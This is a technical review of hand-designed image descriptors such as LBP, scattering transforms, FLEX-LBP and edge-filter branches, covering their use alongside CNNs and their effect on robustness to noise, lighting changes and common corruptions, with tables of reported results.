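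Gray-world normalisation assumes that the colours in a scene average to gray, and it removes real colour when that assumption is false. A lawn and a brick wall both end up with an average of 1 in every channel, and only the variation around the average remains. On a set of tissue images, where stain colour helps to identify the tissue type and hardly varies for other reasons, the normalisation lowered the accuracy of Alimoussa and El Kaid's fixed descriptor by 3.0 points. On their six main collections, it raised accuracy by only 0.15 points on average.

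### The invariances side by side

Of the 15 common corruptions, brightness and contrast come closest to the change $ax+b$, so HOG and LBP should lose the least accuracy on those two. They should do badly on noise unless smoothing or median sampling comes first. None of the formulas cancels blur.

| Descriptor | What it ignores | What it is sensitive to | Class information it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
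| Sobel gradient | Offset; its direction also ignores gain | Noise, blur; its strength follows gain | Overall brightness |
| Canny edge map | Offset; gain, if the thresholds follow the noise | Noise, texture, blur | Colour, shading, edge strength, very thin lines |
| HOG | Offset; gain within a block (roughly); small shifts (roughly) | Noise in flat areas, borders of shadows, rotation | Absolute contrast, exact position of edges, colour if the input is gray |
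| LBP histogram | Any strictly increasing change of gray levels | Noise where contrast is low, overexposure, rotation in the basic version | Contrast, overall brightness, layout |
| Gabor filter | Offset (roughly); slow shading and very fine detail (roughly) | Gain, blur, changes of angle or scale | Patterns at angles and widths outside the filter bank |
| Co-occurrence energy and entropy | Any one-to-one change of gray levels | Noise, fixed boundaries between levels, direction | Which levels occur, layout |
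| Co-occurrence contrast | Offset | Gain, noise, direction | Overall brightness, layout |
| Colour histogram | Any rearrangement of the pixels | Gain, offset, colour of the light | Shape and texture |
| Gray-world normalisation | A separate gain in each channel | Offset, mixed lighting, a dominant colour | Average colour |
| Median sampling | Isolated wrong pixels; other noise in part | Detail close to the size of the patch | Lines one pixel wide |

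## How much should be fixed by hand, and how much learned?

Every classical descriptor contains numbers that someone has to choose. LBP needs a radius, a set of sampling angles and a threshold, and an edge histogram needs filters and a cut-off. A designer can keep all of these numbers fixed, let training adjust some of them within an otherwise fixed formula, or use them only as starting values for training. The most fully learned option is to drop the formula and have the network learn every filter from scratch.

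A fixed stage needs no training data, and an invariance derived from a formula holds for every image, including images unlike the training set. But one setting rarely suits every task. Alimoussa and El Kaid found that the same change to an LBP could raise accuracy by several points on one texture collection and lower it by as much on another. A compromise is to learn a few numbers inside a fixed formula, which may take only a few hundred images and still lets people understand what each number does. Learning everything takes the most data, but nobody has to decide in advance what to discard.

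### The scattering transform

At the fixed end, the most thoroughly studied front end is the scattering transform, a cascade of wavelet filters, absolute values and local averages. A wavelet is a short wave whose weights sum to zero. The wavelets used here are close relatives of the Gabor filter. Each has a cosine and a sine version, and the set covers $L$ angles and $J$ widths, each width double the one before. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, define three groups of outputs:

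$$S_0x=x\star\phi_J,$$

$$S_1x(j_1,\theta_1)=|x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|\star\phi_J,$$

$$S_2x(j_1,j_2,\theta_1,\theta_2)=\big||x\star\psi_{j_1,\theta_1}|\star\psi_{j_2,\theta_2}\big|\star\phi_J,\qquad j_1<j_2.$$

Here $\star$ is convolution, $\psi_{j,\theta}$ is the wavelet of width $j$ and angle $\theta$, and $\phi_J$ is a Gaussian average over a window of about $2^J$ pixels. After averaging, the transform keeps one value for every $2^J$ pixels in each direction.

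$S_0$ is a blurred, shrunken picture. Shifting the original by much less than $2^J$ pixels hardly changes $S_0$, but the fine detail is lost. The wavelets in $S_1$ recover some of that detail. Averaging their outputs directly would give zero, because the positive and negative parts of a wave cancel. Taking the absolute value first prevents this, because it combines the cosine and sine outputs much as the sum of squares does for Gabor filters. The average therefore measures how strong a pattern of stripes is, but not where each stripe begins.

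$S_1$ doesn't capture how the strength varies within the window. Faint stripes that fill the window can have the same average as strong stripes that come in short bursts. Applying wavelets again before averaging gives $S_2$, which separates the two cases. A third round would add very little energy, so the transform usually stops there.

Each colour channel produces $1+JL+\tfrac12J(J-1)L^2$ outputs per position. With $J=2$ and $L=8$ that is 81, or 243 for the three channels. A CIFAR-10 picture becomes an 8 by 8 grid with 243 numbers at each point, which represents position more coarsely but texture much more explicitly. The grid holds 15,552 numbers in all, about five times as many as the original picture.

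A change from $x$ to $ax+b$ affects the outputs in a simple way. The offset $b$ reaches only $S_0$, because wavelets sum to zero, and the gain $a$ multiplies everything else. The scattering transform therefore doesn't ignore contrast, and the back end has to deal with it. As for noise, the transform never moves two pictures further apart than they already were, and it responds almost linearly to small deformations, so a single linear layer can learn to cancel them. (That first guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A classifier can still be very sensitive to small differences in its input, and the later section on adversarial perturbations takes this up.)

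The averaging destroys more information as $J$ increases. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) started from random noise and adjusted it until its scattering coefficients matched those of a 256 by 256 pixel photograph. Up to $J=4$, this produced a good copy of the photograph. At $J=5$ and 6, the coefficients matched almost perfectly, but several corners and borders were missing, so quite different pictures can have nearly the same coefficients. From $J=7$, only some of the textures were recovered. They therefore kept $J$ below 5 in their classifiers.

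### Scattering in front of a ResNet

*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2013) had suggested initializing the first layers of a deep network with wavelet filters. In the 2017 hybrids, that stage was fixed and never trained. Oyallon and colleagues put a 10-layer ResNet behind a scattering transform with $J=3$ and compared it with an ordinary ResNet-18 under the same training settings. On ImageNet, the hybrid scored 68.7% with 12.8 million learned parameters, and the ResNet-18 scored 68.9% with 11.7 million. A much larger ResNet-200 reached 78.3% in the same comparison, so neither was state of the art. But the result showed that a network of this size could do without learned early layers and lose almost no accuracy on clean images.

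In a stricter version, three learned layers processed each patch of 16 by 16 pixels separately, and only the final layers combined the patches. This version scored 57.0%, about the same as AlexNet (56.9%) and slightly above two older pipelines built on hand-designed local descriptors (55.6% and 54.3%).

Fixed filters should matter more when there are few labelled images to learn from. On CIFAR-10, Oyallon and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, with and without scattering on small random subsets. The last row uses the full training set:

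| Labelled training images | Wide ResNet | Scattering + Wide ResNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7% | 38.9% | +4.2 |
| 500 | 46.5% | 54.7% | +8.2 |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 62.0% | +2.0 |
| 50,000 | 95.7% | 93.1% | −2.6 |

The gain rises, then shrinks and becomes a loss. Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar rise and fall when they cleaned up noisy images before classifying them. One would expect this pattern if the front end helps by making learning easier, though I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

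The difference at 1,000 images is no larger than the variation between subsets. The hybrid in the last row was a wider network than the one in the other rows. Its training recipe also came from networks that work on pixels, which may account for part of the loss.

STL-10 has larger images, 96 by 96 pixels, and its standard test allows 1,000 labelled images per run. The scattering hybrid scored 76.0%, against 70.1% for the best earlier network trained on labelled images alone and 75.4% for a method that also used the dataset's 100,000 unlabelled images. The gap between 76.0% and 70.1% is weaker evidence for scattering than the CIFAR-10 comparison, because the two networks were developed separately and differ in other ways too.

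Oyallon and colleagues replaced the scattering transform in a trained CIFAR-10 hybrid with a five-layer CNN and trained only the CNN. Accuracy fell by about one point from 91.4%. This probably understates what learned layers can do, because the CNN had to work with later layers that had been trained on scattering output. The CNN also lacks the scattering transform's proven stability to deformation.

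### Fixed features beside a learned network

Later work changed this design in two ways. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) kept the cascade but let training adjust the few parameters that generate the wavelets, mainly to help with small labelled datasets. In *Efficient Hybrid Network*, Minskiy and Bober (2022) kept the wavelets fixed but no longer used them to replace early layers. They argue that hybrids that stack a network on top of scattering tend to perform worse than ordinary networks when data is plentiful, because the network cannot recover the information the transform discards.

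Minskiy and Bober's network feeds scattering coefficients into EfficientNet, a compact CNN, at two early points. At each point a small block joins the coefficients to the network's own features, and learned layers set the weight of each channel. Mean average precision, which suits collections with classes of unequal size, rose from 54.23 to 60.24 on a collection of 256 kinds of object, from 94.63 to 97.75 on flowers, and by 2.52 and 2.07 points on two versions of a chest-scan task. When they left the scattering features out of the blocks, the average fell by 5.08 points, to below plain EfficientNet, so the extra layers alone don't explain the gain.

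They present this as a success with full training data, but the full training sets held only about 5,300 to 23,800 images, and every network started from scratch. A larger EfficientNet scored 49.07 on the 256 objects, against 54.23 for the small one, which suggests that both had too few examples. The average gain also grew from 3.43 points to 4.77 when they kept only a quarter of the training images. These results look more like the upper rows of the CIFAR-10 table than a reversal of its last row. The hybrid also ran about 60% slower.

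Other designers use several kinds of hand-designed feature at once. In *Decomposing images in a PRISM*, Campos, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) turn one picture into several "views": ordinary texture and gradient statistics, graphs of neighbouring regions, sequences of pixels read along a path, and frequency patterns. Hand-designed formulas summarise each view, and a small network with a separate branch for each view combines the summaries.

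More views did not always help. On a collection of paintings in 125 styles, views of the same family largely duplicated each other, and three views added nothing once the rest were included. Two views lowered accuracy when a plain network received all the features together, but not when each view had its own branch. To check that the benefit of mixing views did not come only from having more features, Campos and colleagues fixed the number of features at 128. Error still fell faster with additional training images for the mixed views than for ordinary image descriptors.

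They then averaged the system's predictions with those of a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, rose from 50.1% to 55.0% on the 125 styles and from 62.9% to 65.6% on oil paintings, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on photographs of materials. Across seven collections, they report four improvements and no significant loss. Besides the views, the added system included a Fisher vector, an older encoding that pools many local descriptors, and a text description from a pretrained model. The text contributed little, but without the Fisher vector the views sometimes lowered the network's accuracy. Averaging two ordinary networks often raises accuracy too, but the combination was compared only with a single network. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the results measure clean accuracy, not accuracy under distribution shift.

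### Histograms that training can adjust

Histogram descriptors are hard to adjust through training. Training changes a parameter only if a slight change to it would alter the error, and a slight change to an LBP threshold leaves almost every bit the same. The computed gradient is therefore zero, and the threshold stays where it started. Counting pixels into bins causes the same problem, because a pixel either falls in a bin or doesn't.

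Peeples and colleagues solve this by softening the steps. Their neural version of LBP works as follows:

1. Eight small filters subtract the centre pixel from each of its neighbours.
2. A smooth or piecewise linear function takes the place of the threshold.
3. A weighted sum, with weights that start at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, packs the eight results into one number.
4. A "histogram layer" counts the numbers in soft bins.

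A soft bin with centre $\mu$ counts a value $v$ as

$$e^{-\gamma^2(v-\mu)^2},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes the bin narrower. With $\gamma=1$, a value at the centre counts as 1, a value one unit away as 0.37 and a value two units away as 0.02. Every step now has a useful slope, so training can change the filters, the weights, and the centres and widths of the bins. The edge histogram gets similar treatment, with eight Sobel filters as its starting point.

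The tests used a single descriptor stage followed by one linear layer. On FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, the fixed edge histogram scored 86.94%. The softened copy with everything frozen scored 83.82%, so the approximation lowered the score by about three points. Learning only the filters raised it to 89.09%, learning only the bins to 88.81%, and learning both to 89.74%. Random starting values gave 89.13%, so starting from the Sobel filters instead added about 0.6 points.

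Trainable LBP did better when it started from random filters than from hand-set ones. Fixed LBP scored 71.66%, while the trainable version scored 85.54% starting from LBP's own values and up to 87.50% starting from random filters. Peeples and colleagues suspect that LBP's filters limit what training can reach because they are zero almost everywhere. The gaps between fixed and learned versions were larger on colour pictures. On blood cells, learning raised scores from 66.33% to 83.60% for the edge histogram and from 43.25% to 76.06% for LBP.

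Softening LBP removes its exact invariance to contrast, a loss that doesn't show up on clean pictures. The function that Peeples and colleagues use in step 2 sets negative differences to zero but keeps positive ones at their full size, so its output changes with contrast. Suppose two neighbours are 10 and 5 levels brighter than the centre, with weights 1 and 2. LBP gives the code 3 at any contrast, while the softened version gives 20, or 40 if the contrast doubles. Training would have to restore the invariance. Soft bins also treat neighbouring codes as similar, although 127 and 128 differ in all eight bits.

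Peeples and colleagues suggest that their version keeps some of LBP's tolerance to illumination. A test by Alimoussa and El Kaid points the other way. They trained the neural LBP on one set of texture pictures and tested it on two others. It scored 91.62% when only the resolution differed and 28.79% when the lamp differed. An ordinary gray LBP scored about 64% on both. (They ran the neural LBP on its own, whereas its designers meant it to serve as a layer in deeper networks.)

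### FLEX-LBP: hard codes, learned settings

FLEX-LBP, the descriptor that Alimoussa and El Kaid designed, trains the settings of an LBP without softening its output. It has three branches that sample the picture at small, medium and large distances. Each branch stores 30 numbers, which makes 90 in total:

- nine for a colour transform, which mixes red, green and blue into three new channels
- four radii, so that the ring of neighbours can stretch in some directions
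- eight angles
- eight thresholds, one per neighbour
- one for the number of gray levels

Each branch compares the centre pixel in one channel with neighbours in the same channel or another, which gives nine pairs of channels. For each pair, it records one code for the signs of the differences and another for whether their sizes exceed the average for that picture. Limits keep each radius within its branch's range, and the angles stay in order around the circle.

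The network uses exact bits and exact counts whenever it computes a descriptor, in training and afterwards. Only the computation of slopes uses a smooth substitute. This trick, called a straight-through estimator, replaces a hard step $q(u)$ with

$$q_{\text{STE}}(u)=q(u)+\tilde q(u)-\mathrm{sg}[\tilde q(u)],$$

where $\tilde q$ is a smooth version of the step and $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the software to treat its contents as a constant when it computes slopes. The last two terms cancel, so the output is exactly $q(u)$, but the slope is that of $\tilde q$. For a bit that depends on a difference $d$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the slope is $10\,\sigma(10d)(1-\sigma(10d))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve. It is 2.5 at a tie and 0.07 at a difference of 0.5. Near-ties therefore drive almost all of the learning.

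These slopes are wrong because the estimator uses the wrong bins. For example, flipping the highest bit turns code 7 into code 135, but the estimator calculates the effect from bins 7 and 8 instead of bins 7 and 135. Alimoussa and El Kaid also tried a version that uses the correct bins, but it trained worse on seven of eight benchmarks. The errors in the slopes may affect learning, but they cannot make the descriptor differ between training and use.

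The ablation tested versions of the same descriptor that differed in which parameters were learned and which were fixed. The table shows the main versions and, for comparison, features from a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and used without further training. The "nearest neighbour" columns show results when each test picture is given the label of the most similar training picture. The linear readout is a simple classifier fitted to the training labels.

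| What the training images adjust | Six collections, nearest neighbour | Six collections, linear readout | Added noise, nearest neighbour | New illuminant, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.55% | 86.52% | 74.71% | 32.54% |
| Radii, angles and thresholds | 83.10% | 87.44% | 83.10% | 33.83% |
| Radii, angles, thresholds and colour transform | 83.23% | 89.07% | 74.88% | 26.74% |
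| Nothing (frozen ResNet-50) | 80.85% | 86.74% | 92.57% | 72.61% |

Learning the radii, angles and thresholds raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 3.55 points on average. Of 30 comparisons, each with one collection and one random starting point, 22 showed significant gains and none showed a significant loss. Learning the colour transform as well was riskier. It raised accuracy by 15.50 points on wood flooring but lowered it by 2.56 on a collection of materials whose test pictures show physical samples absent from training. With the linear readout, the average gain from learning the radii, angles and thresholds fell to 0.92 points, so a better classifier could achieve much of the improvement without learning them.

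Alimoussa and El Kaid did equally well by choosing a different code by hand. They replaced their own codes with local ternary patterns, an older variant with a fixed dead zone that separates small differences from large ones. With nothing learned, the average was 83.22%, against 83.10% for the learned geometry and thresholds. On some collections, the absolute size of the differences identifies the class. Their own code discards this information by comparing sizes with the image's average, and adjusting the radii and thresholds doesn't restore it.

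### Ninety numbers against 23.5 million

The descriptor has 60 learned numbers, fitted to between 114 and 4,000 images, while ResNet-50 has 23.5 million parameters. With nearest-neighbour matching, the descriptor scored 83.10% and ResNet-50's features scored 80.85%, but this is an unusual way to use a network's features. With the linear readout, the descriptor's lead shrank to 87.44% against 86.74%, and that lead depended on the wood-flooring collection. On the other five collections, ResNet-50 led by 93.56% to 90.44%.

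Differences in robustness are clearer in the individual collections than in the averages. When the test pictures showed new physical samples of a material, such as a different piece of cloth or wood, ResNet-50's ImageNet features scored higher than FLEX-LBP's texture codes, with 87.52% against 82.04% using nearest neighbours and 93.93% against 76.24% using the linear readout. When the test pictures differed from the training pictures only in resolution, FLEX-LBP scored higher with nearest neighbours, at 96.41% against 88.82%.

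Alimoussa and El Kaid did not fine-tune the ResNet or try newer networks, and they expect fine-tuned models to keep an advantage. The practical case for FLEX-LBP is mostly its small size. Its parameters take up 360 bytes, compared with 94 megabytes for the ResNet. It processes an image in 35 to 40 milliseconds on one processor thread, while the ResNet takes 124, but the two take about the same time on a graphics card.

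### What noise and a new lamp did

The last two columns of the table come from test sets in which the textures stay the same and only the recording changes. One set has faint noise added to the pictures, and the other was photographed under different lamps. The training pictures are the same for both.

The fixed colour descriptor scored only about 33% under the new lamps. To find out why, Alimoussa and El Kaid paired each test picture with the training picture of the same piece of texture. They found that these lamps multiply the three colour channels by different gains, which preserves comparisons within a channel but reverses comparisons between channels. The descriptor scored 79.12% using only the within-channel codes and 21.36% using only the between-channel codes. Under noise, the between-channel codes did better, scoring 75.29% against 54.56%, because two channels often differ by more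 than the noise.

They then changed the input and left the descriptor alone. The figures below come from one run of the fixed descriptor:

| Input to the fixed descriptor | Added noise | New illuminant |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered colour | 74.12% | 33.49% |
| Median filter | 95.07% | 33.16% |
| Gray-world normalisation | 55.15% | 96.99% |
| Gray-world normalisation and median sampling | 92.35% | 96.07% |
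| Brightness only | 66.03% | 93.38% |

Each repair helps with the problem it was made for but does nothing for the other, or makes it worse. Gray-world normalisation lowered the score by 19 points under noise, probably because it removes the large differences between channels that had protected the between-channel codes. Using both repairs together handles both problems. However, Alimoussa and El Kaid acknowledge that they chose these repairs after studying the descriptor's failures on the same test sets. The 95% and 97% results therefore show that the diagnosis was right, but don't predict how the descriptor would do on a shift that nobody had examined.

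The same repairs helped ResNet-50 much less. A median filter raised it from 92.57% to 93.97% under noise, and gray-world normalisation raised it from 72.61% to 82.43% under the new lamps. ResNet-50 had been far ahead of the fixed descriptor in both conditions, but once both had the repairs, it was roughly level under noise and behind under the new lamps.

Learning the colour transform along with everything else lowered accuracy under the new lamps by 5.68 points on average. The transform mixes the original channels, so even a comparison within one new channel partly compares red with green. Learned thresholds also reduced accuracy, because a change in brightness can flip a bit. Suppose a neighbour is 10 levels brighter than the centre and the threshold is 8, so the bit is 1. If the light halves, the difference falls to 5 and the bit becomes 0. With LBP's usual threshold of zero, the bit would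 stay at 1. Within single channels, accuracy under the new lamps was 77.79% for the fixed descriptor and 40.66% for the one with learned thresholds and geometry. With gray-world normalisation, the learned version reached 92.21%, still below the fixed descriptor's 96.99%, because the learned thresholds had been fitted to unnormalised pixel values.

### Can training supply a missing invariance?

Alimoussa and El Kaid conclude that learning "cannot create an invariance to a change" that the training images do not contain. The invariance has to come from the formula, the way the input is prepared, or training images that include the change.

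A good argument for fixing some settings by hand is that training uses only the error on the training images. If two settings produce the same codes on those images, they have the same error, even if one of them fails under a different lamp. Holding back some training images for validation doesn't help, since those were taken under the same lamp. In the FLEX-LBP experiments, the resolution, noise and lamp tests share one training set. Validation scores were therefore nearly identical for the three, while test accuracies differed by more than 50 points.

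Taken literally, though, "cannot" is too strong. No training picture had added noise, yet learning the thresholds alone raised accuracy under noise from 58.09% to 64.85%, before the final processing of the histograms. A threshold that ignores small differences because that helps separate the classes also ignores some noise. Two descriptors whose filters are learned without labels did better still. PCANet, which learns its filters from the training pictures, and BSIF, which learns them from natural images, scored about 98% on both tests without repair. However, Alimoussa and El Kaid chose the best of several variants of each using the test pictures, which inflates the descriptors' scores.

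Both methods turn filter outputs into bits and count the resulting codes, much as LBP does, so part of their robustness probably comes from the steps fixed by hand. A weaker version of the lesson fits all of these results. Training gives no reason to prefer a setting that still works after an unseen change over one that doesn't. It may still produce the robust setting, because that setting also helps distinguish the classes or because the fixed steps favour it, but this isn't guaranteed.

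Fixing every feature by hand does not guarantee robustness. The fixed colour descriptor scored 33% under the new lamps because its designers had included comparisons between channels. The plain gray LBP scored 64% under the same lamps, but only 13% under noise. A network can also learn invariance to lighting from its training images. ResNet-50 had been trained on photographs taken in many kinds of light, which may be why it still scored 72.61%. Alimoussa and El Kaid did not artificially vary their training images, so their results don't show whether randomly changing the colour channels during training would have worked as well as gray-world normalisation.

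### What readable parameters are good for

The remaining argument for hand-designed stages is that people can understand them. FLEX-LBP is a good test case because each of its learned parameters has a plain meaning. The largest sampling radius grew from 10.00 to 10.21 pixels on one set of textures and shrank to 9.39 on tissue images, and for each dataset the direction of change was the same in every repetition. A user can check whether such a change makes sense. But the changes are small, partly because the limits and penalties in training keep the parameters near their starting values. Knowing that a radius is 9.39 pixels also doesn't explain why a particular tissue image received its label.

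The repair of the lamp failure was the more valuable result, and the learned numbers contributed little to it. Alimoussa and El Kaid diagnosed the failure on the fixed descriptor. Because each part of that front end had a known function, they could switch off the between-channel comparisons and watch the accuracy recover. They also needed test pictures matched one to one with training pictures, which a hospital with a new scanner would rarely have. Someone who only suspected a change of lamp could have tried gray-world normalisation on any classifier, without understanding how the classifier worked.

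Their back end was also about as simple as possible. With a nearest-neighbour rule, a broken code leads directly to a wrong match. If a deep network replaced that rule, people could still read the histograms and switch groups of them off, but each histogram would affect the label through millions of learned weights. A fixed front end makes at least the first learned layer easier to study. In their 2017 scattering hybrid, Oyallon and colleagues knew which angle and width each input to that layer stood for. They could see that the layer mostly averaged over neighbouring angles, which makes it tolerant of small local rotations. When they rewrote its weights as waves over angle and deleted 80% of them, ImageNet accuracy fell by only about two points. They did not extend the analysis to the second and third learned layers, whose inputs no longer correspond to known angles and widths.

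## Do edge features help against noise, blur and weather?

The usual case for giving a CNN edge features has two premises. One is that CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture (surface patterns such as fur or brick) and rely less on outlines. The other is that noise, blur and bad weather damage texture more than outlines. If both are true, a network that receives edges directly should lose less accuracy on corrupted pictures.

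### A cat with an elephant's skin

The first premise comes largely from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One shows the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then had to choose a single class. The shape bias is

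$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9% and ResNet-50 only 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, and it was more accurate than one trained on the original pictures under most of the distortions they tried. Training on both sets together lowered the AlexNet-normalised error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. They attributed the improvement to the network's use of shape, which stays fairly stable when noise or snow disturbs the texture.

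In the appendix to Geirhos and colleagues' paper, the network trained only on repainted pictures scored 77.3 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. This is partly because it was less accurate on clean photographs (60.2% against 76.1%). Its error was lower than the ordinary network's on Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but higher on defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. That would be a problem for an edge front end, since blur removes sharp edges.

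### More shape, same errors

Repainting makes texture useless and also makes the training pictures more varied. Mummadi and colleagues separated these effects on 20 ImageNet classes. They trained each ResNet-18 first on one kind of altered picture and then on a mixture of those pictures and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The table shows how many of 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture each network labelled by shape and how many by texture, along with its accuracy on the 15 common corruptions.

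| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Using edge maps quadrupled the number of answers based on shape but lowered the score on corrupted pictures by 2.7 points. The most robust network gave fewer than half as many shape-based answers as the edge-map network. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in the training images produces the robustness, and that shape bias is a by-product.

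The ranking by shape bias depends somewhat on the measure. The edge-map network gave more shape answers than the network trained on repainted photographs, but by the formula above its shape bias is lower, at 75% compared with 94%. By both measures, edge maps made the network much more shape-biased than ordinary training did, without making it more robust.

Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps only to train these networks, so the experiment tests whether shape bias improves robustness, not whether edge features help as an input. Another of their experiments may be more relevant to front ends. They kept all the filters of an ordinary network and retuned only the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers, using corrupted pictures. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur. The ordinary filters were evidently already picking up enough information,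 but the network was weighting it wrongly.

The second premise, that outlines survive corruption better than textures, is about half right. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50s on shape features alone, such as Canny edge maps, or on texture alone, using pictures cut into tiles and shuffled. Both kinds reached 70% accuracy on features from clean pictures. On features from corrupted pictures, shape did slightly better, but both fell sharply, shape to 28% and texture to 23%. Shape's advantage came entirely from man-made objects (33% against 20%), while texture was slightly ahead for animals.

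In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained two networks on ordinary photographs, each of which had a 50% chance of being replaced by its shape version for one network or its shuffled version for the other. The shape-trained network averaged 45.6%, against 41.3% for the other. It did better on all three kinds of noise and on fog (54.6% against 43.6%), but worse on all four kinds of blur, most clearly zoom blur (44.2% against 50.8%). The comparison includes no network trained on photographs alone, so it doesn't show whether either network beat ordinary training.

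### Do networks rely on texture at all?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They point out that the repainted pictures carry over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, and that the texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. They also note that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that the pictures separate shape and texture imperfectly.

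Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy the network keeps. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away much of the texture. It kept 83% when the picture was shuffled in a 3 by 3 grid of tiles, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid. They conclude that the network depends on local shape, such as the parts of an object. With the 6 by 6 grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, so the weakness comes partly from the training and is not inherent to CNNs.

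Comparing those percentages assumes that smoothing and shuffling do equal damage. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to equalise the damage by measuring how far each operation pushes the classes together in a fixed space of wavelet features. They then compared blurring and warping the pictures at equal damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape after all. But this result depends on the damage measure, which Jiang and colleagues fitted to the same 800 pictures that they scored with it. With up to 512 feature dimensions for that many pictures, the measure may not match real damage closely.

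The dispute is unresolved, but a designer of front ends does not need to resolve it. A Sobel filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and responds to a hair in a cat's fur as readily as to the outline of its ear, so a bank of such filters passes on texture as well as shape. The designer can measure directly whether the bank makes a network more robust.

### How ODF-Net works

ODF-Net, the parallel-branch hybrid from 2026, is the most detailed test so far of fixed edge filters on common corruptions. Patel and colleagues trained it on clean pictures only. Its edge branch works as follows:

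1. Average the red, green and blue values to get a grey picture.
2. Apply 16 Sobel filters, turned in steps of 11.25 degrees, and take the absolute value of each response.
3. Divide each of the 16 resulting maps by its own average over the picture.
4. Pass the maps through three learned stages, which contain five "diffusion blocks" and shrink the maps from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8.
5. Join the result to the features of an ordinary ResNet, and let two small convolutional layers and a linear classifier produce the label.

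The filter at angle $\theta$ is $G_\theta=\cos\theta\,G_x+\sin\theta\,G_y$, where $G_x$ and $G_y$ are the two standard Sobel filters. All 16 responses at a pixel can therefore be computed from the two Sobel responses, $g_x$ and $g_y$. The bank represents the gradient's strength and direction in a form that later layers can use easily, but it adds no information beyond those two responses.

Step 3 computes

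$$\hat e_\theta=\frac{|x*G_\theta|}{\varepsilon+\operatorname{mean}|x*G_\theta|},$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$. An offset has already disappeared in the Sobel filter, and the division cancels a gain, so the edge branch ignores any uniform change of brightness and contrast.

Each diffusion block first smooths its input $X$ by

$$X'=X+0.12\,\Delta X,$$

where $\Delta X$ is the sum of the differences between a value and its four neighbours. Written out, the new value is 0.52 times the old one plus 0.12 times each neighbour. Learned filters then process $X'$, and the block adds the unsmoothed $X$ back to the result. Patel and colleagues intend this to spread evidence along contours and close the gaps that corruption leaves.

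### What it gained and lost

ODF-Net's 5.8-point gain with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, from 70.16% to 75.97%, averages over very uneven results. Glass blur, which swaps pixels with others nearby, improved most, from 52.3% to 69.7%. Fog went the other way, from 75.6% to 72.0%. Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes. The table gives ODF-Net's lead over the full ResNet in percentage points:

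| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.1 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |
| All 15 corruptions | +5.8 | +5.8 | +2.3 | +6.2 |
| Gaussian noise | +10.6 | +16.2 | +3.1 | +10.0 |
| Impulse noise | +7.1 | +8.0 | −2.1 | +3.8 |
| Glass blur | +17.4 | +19.0 | +5.1 | +7.9 |
| Defocus blur | +4.0 | +4.4 | +3.2 | +6.7 |
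| Snow | +4.5 | +4.2 | +2.0 | +5.7 |
| Fog | −3.6 | −8.5 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Brightness | 0.0 | −2.2 | 0.0 | +3.5 |
| Contrast | +7.1 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +4.1 |
| Pixelation | +9.5 | +10.5 | +10.4 | +10.4 |

Pixelation is the only corruption with a large gain in all four columns, and it accounts for 0.7 of the 2.3 points gained in the third. Part of the gain in the fourth column comes from ODF-Net also doing better on clean pictures there. If you subtract the difference on clean pictures from each column, fog shows a loss in all four.

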